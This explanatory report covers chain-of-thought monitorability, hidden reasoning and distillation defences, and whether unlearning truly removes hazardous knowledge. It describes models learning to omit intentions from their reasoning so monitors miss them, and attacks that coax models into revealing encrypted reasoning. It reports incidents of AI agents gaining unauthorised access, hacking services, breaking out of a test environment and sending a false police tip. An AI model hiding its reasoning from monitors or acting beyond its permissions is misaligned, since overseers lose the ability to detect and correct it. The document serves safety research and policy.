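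A low score on CoT-Control is limited evidence about how a model would respond to penalties. The test measures whether a model can deliberately change its reasoning when instructed, at the first attempt. Training with a penalty changes the network over many attempts, by rewarding whatever reasoning happens to avoid being flagged. A model could therefore score close to zero on CoT-Control and still learn to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI accepts that low controllability doesn't guarantee monitorability, partly because direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor.

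Controllability and monitorability are only loosely connected. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared them across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test used. GPT-6 Astra's much higher controllability has since weakened the reassurance further.

### Why developers avoid the penalty

Developers have good reasons to want cleaner reasoning. They may want to show it to users, and a model deciding whether to refuse a request for a dangerous chemical might write down how to make it. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) strongly recommends against applying strong training pressure to the reasoning of the most advanced models, and urges extreme caution even with light pressure. It suggests that a separate model could summarise the reasoning for users.

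A developer that exercises this restraint might release a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor. Baker and colleagues call the lost capability or added expense a monitorability tax.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI was not running its monitor at the time, but has said that the monitor would probably have caught the activity. Catching it would have depended on the agents' reasoning still revealing what they were doing.

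Some companies have graded their models' reasoning by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after the earlier error.

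OpenAI found a similar mistake in its training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where a grader with access to the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that this access had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that discovering the accidental grading would otherwise have raised. Large, obvious damage is now unlikely, but the tests could have missed a small penalty on a rare kind of thought.

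Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in every million, too few to change an average score. But Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million of them would have been penalised. That might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals.

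Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something this worrying. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something damaging, because the model's reasoning about actions would not have changed much. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had an unwanted goal. A later model trained on its outputs could then inherit the goal.

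Redwood thinks two other influences may well matter more than these accidents. One is the pressure on the reasoning that arises even when developers grade only the output. The other is training on text from earlier models, which may already have learned to leave things out. A company that never graded a chain of thought would still have to deal with both.

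## What changes when the reasoning is hidden from users?

A developer can also leave a model's reasoning as it is and restrict who can read it. The model does the same computation and takes the same actions whether or not users see its reasoning, so hiding it doesn't make any single response safer. Hiding it does change who could notice a problem, and the effect differs for the user, an outside evaluator or investigator, and the developer's own monitor.

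### Full text, summaries and encrypted blocks

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, can read everything it writes, because it generates the tokens on their own computer. The developer sees none of this output, so whoever runs the model has to monitor it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hid their models' full reasoning from customers in July 2026. When a customer's program called one of these models, it received the full reasoning as encrypted text, sometimes with a short readable summary. The program sent the encrypted text back with its next request, so the model could continue from its earlier reasoning without the company having to store it.

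Anthropic and OpenAI have since added restrictions. Anthropic says on its support site that users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around a block of reasoning during a conversation. For several other recent Claude models, the rule applies only to new accounts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have a similar rule.

Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't restrict the developer's own monitor, which catches just as much as long as the company runs it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring the model's hidden reasoning in everyday use for deception and harmful intent. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, drew attention to this disclosure. According to AEI, no leading company had explicitly said it was doing this before.

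### The case for a private space

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Pachocki writes that the company did so primarily to protect the reasoning from supervision pressure in the long term, and secondarily to prevent distillation. The 2024 announcement listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, without ranking them.

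The safety argument for hiding reasoning is that it makes a company less tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. A model rewarded only for its final answer has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes as "thought crimes". If users could read the reasoning, an offensive or alarming passage could embarrass the company or cause it legal problems, and the company would be tempted to penalise such passages in training. That can teach a model to leave out its intentions and misbehave anyway.

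Korbak and colleagues considered having developers show users the reasoning so that users can report problems. They worried that doing so would create this same pressure, and made no recommendation either way.

Showing users a summary relieves some of the pressure to shape the reasoning, because if users dislike what they read, the company can adjust the model that writes the summaries instead. But hiding the reasoning removes only one motive for shaping it. A developer may still grade it by accident, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and users who see only summaries can't tell whether a company is following its own rule. Pachocki adds that the rule is getting harder to follow because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and his company has to supervise many of those interactions.

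### Skills that pass through the text

The other safety argument for hiding reasoning is that it makes a model harder to copy through distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes written reasoning as a prime target for people who want to copy a leading model without permission. A copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives bioweapons and cyberattacks as examples of what those safeguards are meant to prevent.

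The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reported the results in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI had a model of Astra's class do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained one copy of another model on the summaries that users would see and a second copy on the full reasoning. Finally, it gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

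OpenAI tested the copies on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The table shows the scores, in percent, when the models could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Benchmark and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
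| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The model learned more from the full reasoning in every case. OpenAI concludes that a model could learn skills from large amounts of this reasoning that apply beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were permitted, and that protecting the reasoning limits this transfer.

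But the advantage depended on having enough tokens for long reasoning. With only about 16,000 tokens, and after reinforcement learning, the model trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the model trained on long reasoning scored 13.6%. That training may have taught it habits that work badly when it has to be brief.

Another result in the table somewhat weakens the argument for secrecy. After light reinforcement learning, the model trained on summaries scored higher on both benchmarks than the model trained on the full text had before that training. Someone who can get only summaries can therefore make up much of the difference with further training. At the end of the experiment, the model trained on summaries still scored 8 to 10 points lower than the one trained on the full text. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, and plans to test others.

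Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers usually test defences right after distillation, but an attacker could keep training the model. When Javaheri and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Using data that anyone can easily get from current commercial models, they improved reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden text. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for an attacker to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. In OpenAI's tests, however, the full text kept a clear advantage, perhaps because OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light or because the cybersecurity tasks depend more on exact steps.

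People also disagree about how unusual distillation is. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as a standard industry technique, though using closed models for it has long been a grey area. Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2 built its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. The safety case for hiding reasoning is somewhat weaker because open-weight models already provide their full reasoning to anyone who wants to train on it. Hiding a closed model's reasoning therefore protects only the skills that open models don't yet have.

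A developer could also alter the reasoning before showing it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to make the text less useful for training other models and to add a watermark that could help a developer recognise a copied model. Users might see more than a summary would show them, but not the text the model actually used. The altered reasoning could look complete and still mislead someone trying to find out why the model acted as it did.

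### How well the secret is kept

Encryption doesn't help if a user can persuade a model to repeat its hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues showed that this was possible on a large scale with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because one model could read encrypted reasoning from another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a real operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated the models into revealing their reasoning, so they did not need to break the encryption. 日本時事新聞 reports that more than 4,000 users made 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July alone, though not all succeeded. OpenAI believes that people connected with Moonshot AI were at the centre of the operation.

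OpenAI now trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and uses classifiers to check users' messages and the models' outputs. GPT-6.2 also discards reasoning if someone changes the conversation that came before it. OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models that adapted their approach as they went. They extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the defences had changed, so the figures don't separate their effects.

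In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic also reports early evidence suggesting that its new methods cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%.

The restrictions also affect ordinary customers. Agents that work for a long time often shorten their history or replace old messages with a summary. When this happens with GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards the reasoning that came after the changed part, so the model has to think again, which takes time and money and can make its answers worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without rewriting it, or using its own tool for shortening conversations. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it still charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's paper doesn't give a rate for mistaken blocks.

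### What a user can no longer check

O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what their agents are doing. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without it, a customer may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something.

O'Shei offers no measurements, but the monitor in Baker and colleagues' programming experiment also missed far more cheating when it had access only to actions and outputs. Customers who can't read a model's reasoning are limited to the same evidence.

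The developer's monitor can't fully make up for hiding the reasoning from users, because developers and users may look for different things. A company that lets an agent order supplies may want to know whether the agent ignored a spending rule, and a patient may want to know whether a casual remark changed the medical advice they got. A monitor built to find deception and harmful intent is unlikely to flag either as serious misconduct, and the developer may not know the spending rule exists.

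Encrypted reasoning can also expose people who share it, since they can't see what it contains. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from records that people had put online. They recovered 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some people had removed sensitive details from the readable part of a record without knowing that the encrypted part still contained them.

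### What a monitor would lose with a summary

A customer or auditor could run a monitor on summaries, but nobody seems to have published a test of how much it would miss. None of the monitors in OpenAI's 2025 evaluation read a summary. The distillation experiment shows that summaries leave out information that helps a model do a task, but this may not be the information that reveals the model's intentions.

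Suppose a monitor that reads the full text flags 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of harmless ones. Its g-mean² score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Now suppose it reads only summaries, which keep the incriminating passage in 60% of the bad cases it would have caught. If it has no other evidence and still clears 95% of harmless cases, it flags 54% of bad cases and its score falls to 0.51.

How well a monitor works from a summary of the reasoning would depend on the summary's purpose. A summary written to tell a user how the model reached its answer might leave out an option the model considered and rejected. One written to remove dangerous or offensive material could cut the passages a monitor needs. A developer that has both the full reasoning and the summary could give each to the same monitor, measure the difference, and publish the result without releasing any reasoning.

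### Access for outside evaluators

If outsiders can't read the reasoning, they have to rely on the developer's own account of how monitorable its models are. This limited OpenAI's choice when it compared its models with those of other companies. It chose three that gave access to their full reasoning: Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already ten months old.

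*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluation, along with code to calculate g-mean². Other researchers can now run these tests on open-weight models, but to repeat them properly on a closed model, they would still need its developer to let them read the reasoning.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that showing people a sanitised summary determines whether those who depend on a model can understand it and whether external auditors can evaluate it after release. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring to become more important for public safety and national security as AI takes on higher-stakes work. That makes it harder to justify leaving all the checking to the developer. Pachocki defends hidden reasoning but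 wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Such auditors wouldn't need to make the reasoning public. They could read it on the developer's computers under a duty of confidentiality, or run their own monitor there and take away only the scores. AISI's tests of Astra before release show that a government body can work with a developer on an unreleased model. But AISI ran out of time to finish its monitorability tests, so auditors would need longer access.

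The distillation argument is much weaker against letting auditors read hidden reasoning, because OpenAI's concern is with large quantities of full reasoning and an auditor can learn something from a small sample. Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen conversations that the developer's monitor had cleared, and found no misconduct. They could then be 95% confident that less than about 1% of cleared conversations contain misconduct they would recognise, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

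But a sample of 300 conversations would almost certainly miss something that happens once in 100,000. So auditors would also have to give the monitor known bad cases and count how many it catches. If the model leaves its intentions out of the text, reading more conversations won't help.

### Finding out what happened after an incident

Access to a model's reasoning matters most when something has already gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. They say AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

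Winter and O'Keefe begin with several incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Independent researchers later discovered that other OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies.

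After an incident like these, records of commands and network traffic can show what an agent did, but they may not show whether it misunderstood its instructions or knew it was breaking them. To fix the problem, the developer needs to know which of these happened. A court might also need to know whether similar reasoning in earlier tests had warned the developer.

If the reasoning exists but is hidden, investigators can ask, or perhaps compel, the company to produce it. Encrypted blocks can complicate this because, unless the company has kept its own copy, the only complete record may be in the customer's files, in a form the customer can't read. Investigators would then need help from both. If the model never wrote the reasoning down, no right of access can recover it. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument against training or architectures that remove reasoning from the text than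 against keeping the text confidential.

Developers can argue that publishing all of a model's reasoning would help others distill the model and create pressure to make the reasoning look good. Neither concern is a strong reason to refuse an investigator who needs the records of one incident and agrees to keep them confidential.

A harder objection is that even confidential access could change how companies train their models. If a model's reasoning can become evidence against its developer, the developer has a legal motive to make that reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues feared the same pressure from public disclosure. An access rule would work better alongside a ban on training models to make their reasoning look harmless. To enforce the ban, auditors would have to inspect how the company trained the model as well as what the model wrote.

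## Does unlearning remove a dangerous ability or only its visible traces?

Developers use unlearning to try to remove an ability from a model, whereas hiding the model's reasoning leaves its abilities unchanged. They usually train a finished model until it can no longer answer questions about a subject such as dangerous viruses. If this removes the ability, monitors have less to catch, because the model can't do that kind of harm however it reasons. But developers mostly judge unlearning by what the model writes afterwards, and a model can stop writing about a subject while retaining the knowledge.

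### Scrambling the internal state

A common method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set contains material the model should lose, such as papers on pathogens, and the retain set contains ordinary text that the model should handle as before. The developer also picks a layer inside the network and looks at the model's internal state there, a long list of numbers. Training then minimises

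loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + γ × average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over the retain set

M(x) is the state that text x produces in the model under training, and M₀(x) is the state it produces in the original model. The vector u is random, c sets its size, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two states. The forget term moves the model's states for dangerous text towards a meaningless state. The retain term keeps its states for ordinary text close to those of the original model. The weight γ sets the balance between the two terms.

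Suppose a state has only two numbers, the meaningless target is (3, 4) and γ is 4. A passage about a virus starts at (1, 0), a squared distance of 4 + 16 = 20 from the target, and later moves to (2, 3), a squared distance of 2. Meanwhile, a recipe drifts from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), a squared distance of 0.25. The loss falls from 20 to 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.

After enough training, text about viruses puts the model in a state that its later layers can't use. But the loss is equally low whether training erases the stored facts or only stops the model from retrieving them from that kind of text.

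### A wrong answer after revealing reasoning

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models and tested them on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The unlearning would have looked fairly successful to a developer who checked only the model's answers.

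Wang and colleagues also had another model sort the reasoning into four categories:

- The reasoning is irrelevant to the question.
- It adds facts that bear on the question or the answer.
- It correctly rules out at least one wrong option.
- It points to the correct answer.

Reasoning counts as forgotten only if it is irrelevant. After RMU, 19.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning texts fell into the other three categories, as did 31.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Some of these may not really be leaks, since a model that knew only general biology could sometimes rule out a wrong option.

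The mismatch between answers and reasoning probably arises because RMU trains the model on documents. A reasoning model's text is more conversational ("Okay, so I need to figure out...") and may not trigger the disturbance that a scientific paper does. The answer test also scores only the chosen letter, while a reader of the reasoning gets the facts themselves.

Methods that train only the final answer can produce a far wider gap. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) tested one that teaches a model to end with "I don't know". Correct answers to questions about the people it was supposed to forget fell from 80.0% to 5.4%, but the average leakage score for its reasoning fell only from 79.5% to 63.5%. Its accuracy on questions about people it was supposed to remember also dropped to 10.4%.

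Wang and colleagues found that leaving the reasoning section empty, as ZeroThink does, only reduced leakage from 19.7% to 18.9%. A penalty on words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a new step of reasoning, left leakage at 19.6%.

### Scrambling the reasoning too

Wang and colleagues therefore extended RMU to the reasoning itself. Their method, R²MU, splits each document in the forget set into segments, prompts the model to reason about each one, and applies RMU's random-target loss to that reasoning. Another loss term keeps the model's internal state unchanged on worked solutions to maths problems, so that the model doesn't forget how to reason in general.

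The table shows the results in percent. The reasoning score is the average over two maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model and method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Reasoning that leaks | Reasoning score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without the maths term | 32.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
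| R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14B, original | 75.7 | 86.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without the maths term | 31.0 | 0.8 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

Scrambling the reasoning without the maths term destroyed the smaller model's ability to reason about anything. With the term, both models kept nearly all of their reasoning skill, and the larger one did much better than it did after ordinary RMU. Every method also reduced the models' general knowledge.

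### Forgotten or only unreadable

R²MU cut leakage in the smaller model from 19.7% to 1.0%, but the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions was about 31%, the same as after RMU. The additional training changed the model's written reasoning, but there is no sign that it removed any more knowledge. The four categories can't show whether the knowledge is gone or has only become unreadable, because gibberish counts as irrelevant reasoning, which counts as success.

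In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used R²MU to make models forget invented authors and found that it produced gibberish. On 95–100% of questions about those authors, the 8-billion-parameter model looped through repeated fragments, never closed its reasoning section and gave no answer. It scored perfectly for forgetting in its answers and nearly perfectly in its reasoning, which Maccoby and Wang attribute to "the absence of legible text". The maths term had protected reasoning about maths, but not about the invented authors.

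If a model keeps part of its knowledge of pathogens after unlearning but writes nonsense whenever the subject comes up, an overseer can't understand its output on the subject that worried its developer, where legibility matters most. The nonsense is at least conspicuous, so a monitor could flag it.

Li, Chen and Ding got quite different results with R²MU on the same invented authors. Their model still solved 49–57% of a set of school maths problems, but it scored only 0.41–0.51 for forgetting in its answers and 0.45–0.57 in its reasoning, where 1 means complete forgetting. The two papers score forgetting differently, and methods of this kind are sensitive to the choice of layer and settings. R²MU did not make the model both forget thoroughly and stay coherent on the forgotten subject in either paper.

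### Readable substitutes

Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, keeps the text readable by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for forbidden information. When the classifier finds the first leak, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a short learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal. In tests on the invented authors, no answer leaked, the reasoning scored 0.98–1.00 for forgetting, and every reply was a coherent refusal. REDaCT took 5.9% more time on forbidden questions and 0.8% more on others. It also worked on indirect questions that combined several of the forbidden facts, although the reasoning score dropped to 0.92 on the smallest set.

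Maccoby and Wang say explicitly that this suppresses knowledge and doesn't delete it. When the model writes that it doesn't know what inspired an author, that is false, because the weights still contain the answer. A provider that logs the original reasoning can still monitor it, since the log includes what the model wrote before the cut. A provider that keeps only the corrected version has a legible record of reasoning that the software redirected.

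To replace the knowledge, CiPO first has the model invent a different answer to each forbidden question and write plausible reasoning that leads to it. It then trains the model to prefer the invented version to its current replies, which are sampled afresh each round so that the training keeps up with new leaks. Li, Chen and Ding chose this over refusals partly because an outsider can infer from consistent refusals which information the developer removed.

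On questions about real public figures, CiPO lowered correct answers from 80.0% to 31.8% and the leakage score for reasoning from 79.5% to 44.5%. Accuracy on people the model was supposed to remember stayed at about 80%. CiPO balanced forgetting and retention better than the other methods, but over half of the original leakage in the reasoning remained.

CiPO also rewards a model for arguing fluently for answers that contradict what it has learned, which is an odd habit to teach a model whose reasoning people want to rely on. If the old facts are still in the weights, the new reasoning is legible and has full coverage but is not faithful, and a monitor would detect nothing unusual. Li, Chen and Ding did not test whether the habit spreads to other subjects. A developer ought to check this before using CiPO on a model it intends to monitor.

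### Leaks that the software gets wrong

Measuring leaks in a model's reasoning can overstate or understate how much it still knows after unlearning, even though a leak seems to prove that the knowledge is still there. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. They then trained the model to unlearn the phrases, using the old answers as examples of what not to write. When they supplied the first six tokens of each phrase, the whole phrase appeared in 60% of answers and 83% of reasoning texts.

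The difference of 23 percentage points doesn't by itself show how much knowledge the model's answers conceal. The model had learned to recite each author's biography in its reasoning, and the unlearning had penalised only its answers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the model repeating a format rather than from knowledge it could use elsewhere.

Li, Fan and Zhuang then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence and left the weights unchanged. The phrase appeared in only 37% of answers, and in 20% when the reasoning section was empty. But when they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the neutral sentence raised the figure to 100%. Because the result depends so much on a few words of context, it is a poor measure of what the network has stored.

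The measurement failed in a cruder way on a second model. At least 60% of that model's outputs lacked the marker that ends the reasoning, so the software treated the reasoning as empty. It reported 8% leakage even though the model produced the full phrase in every answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap between reasoning and answers neither proves hidden memory nor rules it out. They recommend repeating each test with different text in place of the reasoning and measuring how strongly the model predicts each token of the forgotten phrase.

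### Asking indirectly

One way around the problem is to ask questions that require the forgotten knowledge without mentioning it. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without naming them and asks which other fact is true of the same person. In one question, the description is about the Hyperloop transport concept, and the correct option is about the brain-implant company Neuralink.

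In one study, researchers used three methods to make Qwen3-8B unlearn what it knew about Elon Musk, then tested it only on questions it had answered correctly beforehand. Direct recall got much worse, but after one of the methods the model still answered 64.9% of the indirect questions correctly and wrote Musk's name in 92.2% of its reasoning texts. Llama-3-8B seemed to forget more, with accuracy down to 35–40%, but it also lost roughly half or more of what it had known about comparable people, which looks more like general damage than selective forgetting.

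Maharjan and Liu extended the test to other people. For famous people, the unlearned model wrote the forbidden name in more than 74% of its reasoning texts. For obscure people, it never wrote the name but still answered 60–90% of the questions correctly. Searching the reasoning for those names would have found nothing, which could have led someone to conclude that the knowledge was gone. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers will be guesses, though probably not most.

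Writing the name helps the model answer. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while thinking, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the model needed to write the name for some questions and wrote it out of habit for the others. Training that erases the name from the reasoning would therefore remove part of the ability and hide the rest.

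The kind of indirect question matters too. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built six logical types from ordinary facts. A model that has supposedly forgotten that someone was a French citizen may still be able to say on which continent the person held citizenship. They score forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

Forget quality is the relative drop in correct answers after unlearning, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives a forget quality of 75%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method scored 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that work backwards from something false (if she lived in Paris she would live in France, and she doesn't live in France, so she doesn't live in Paris). Another method scored −43.9% on the backwards questions, meaning that the model answered them better after unlearning.

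A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't by itself prove that the model retained the unlearned knowledge, because a model can sometimes deduce a missing fact from others that unlearning didn't target. This distinction hardly matters for preventing misuse, since the user gets the information either way. But to determine what training has done to the network, researchers need tests that act on the model more directly.

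### Trying to bring the knowledge back

Some recovery tests give the model no new information. Qian and colleagues sampled many answers instead of taking the most likely one, repeated key words from the question, and stored the model's weights at lower precision. Repeated sampling will produce some right answers by luck, but on the whole, a fact recovered this way must have been in the weights all along. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the three tests recovered between 59% and 74% of the direct answers that the model had seemed to forget. Answers to questions with several steps were often easier to recover than direct ones.

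No unlearning method that Qian and colleagues tested managed to remove knowledge well, make it hard to recover and also preserve the model's general reasoning. On one set of facts, RMU kept 99.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning ability but removed little of the targeted knowledge. The method that removed the most, with a forget quality of 93.0%, halved the model's reasoning ability.

The most informative test is relearning speed. Researchers train the unlearned model on the material it was meant to forget and compare its progress with that of a model that never saw the material. The comparison is essential because any model will learn the material eventually. If the model that never saw it needs 1,000 training steps to reach a given score and the unlearned one needs 50, most of the knowledge was still there. If both need about 1,000, the test gives no evidence that any knowledge remained.

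Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this test to show that a model's behaviour is weak evidence that an ability is gone. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly the same in both languages and the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They saw the same pattern with multiplication and division.

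Even if an unlearned model behaves exactly like one that never had the knowledge, it may still retain that knowledge, so clean answers and clean reasoning can't show that the knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues could train a never-exposed model for comparison because their language models had only 100 million parameters. The same comparison would be difficult for a leading model because it would mean repeating most of its training.

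### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering dangerous material out of the data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained this way to lack knowledge related to biological threats. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the filter combined keyword lists with a classifier that recognised high-risk text. The models' general abilities didn't suffer, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

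That resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50 for an attacker who has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, a team of AISI and academic researchers, ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to design and study proteins, and developers usually release the weights. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. The strictest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

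Removing all viral proteins from the training data selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on how well their ranking matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. These models write no reasoning, so hidden text can't explain the lower scores.

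But training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in models of every size, using at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion in the original training. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much bigger models, but if it rose in proportion, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost only about $5,000 to $8,000. Summing up the results in October 2026, AISI called filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

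Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about viral proteins, which are only a proxy for the ability to cause harm, and they trained each model once. They also left out the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, since most sequences are public, but material on other dangerous subjects may be much harder to get. They suggest controlling access to the data or to the models as well.

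Fast recovery after unlearning can mean that the old knowledge was still there. A model trained on filtered data has no old knowledge to uncover, so when it recovers quickly, it is because the subject takes little training to learn. Filtering is much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at making that knowledge hard to add later.

### Unlearning, then copying into a fresh network

Developers have to filter data before pretraining, which means classifying an enormous amount of text. Lee and colleagues found a way to get a similar result after pretraining. They applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learned the model's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, because imitation doesn't transfer knowledge that never shows in the outputs. In some cases, the new network relearned the forgotten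 material almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

To save computing power, they also tried damaging the unlearned network instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with a fresh one. Training the damaged network to imitate the unlearned model then repairs it. More damage makes the forgetting more robust but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data but used 60–80% as much compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

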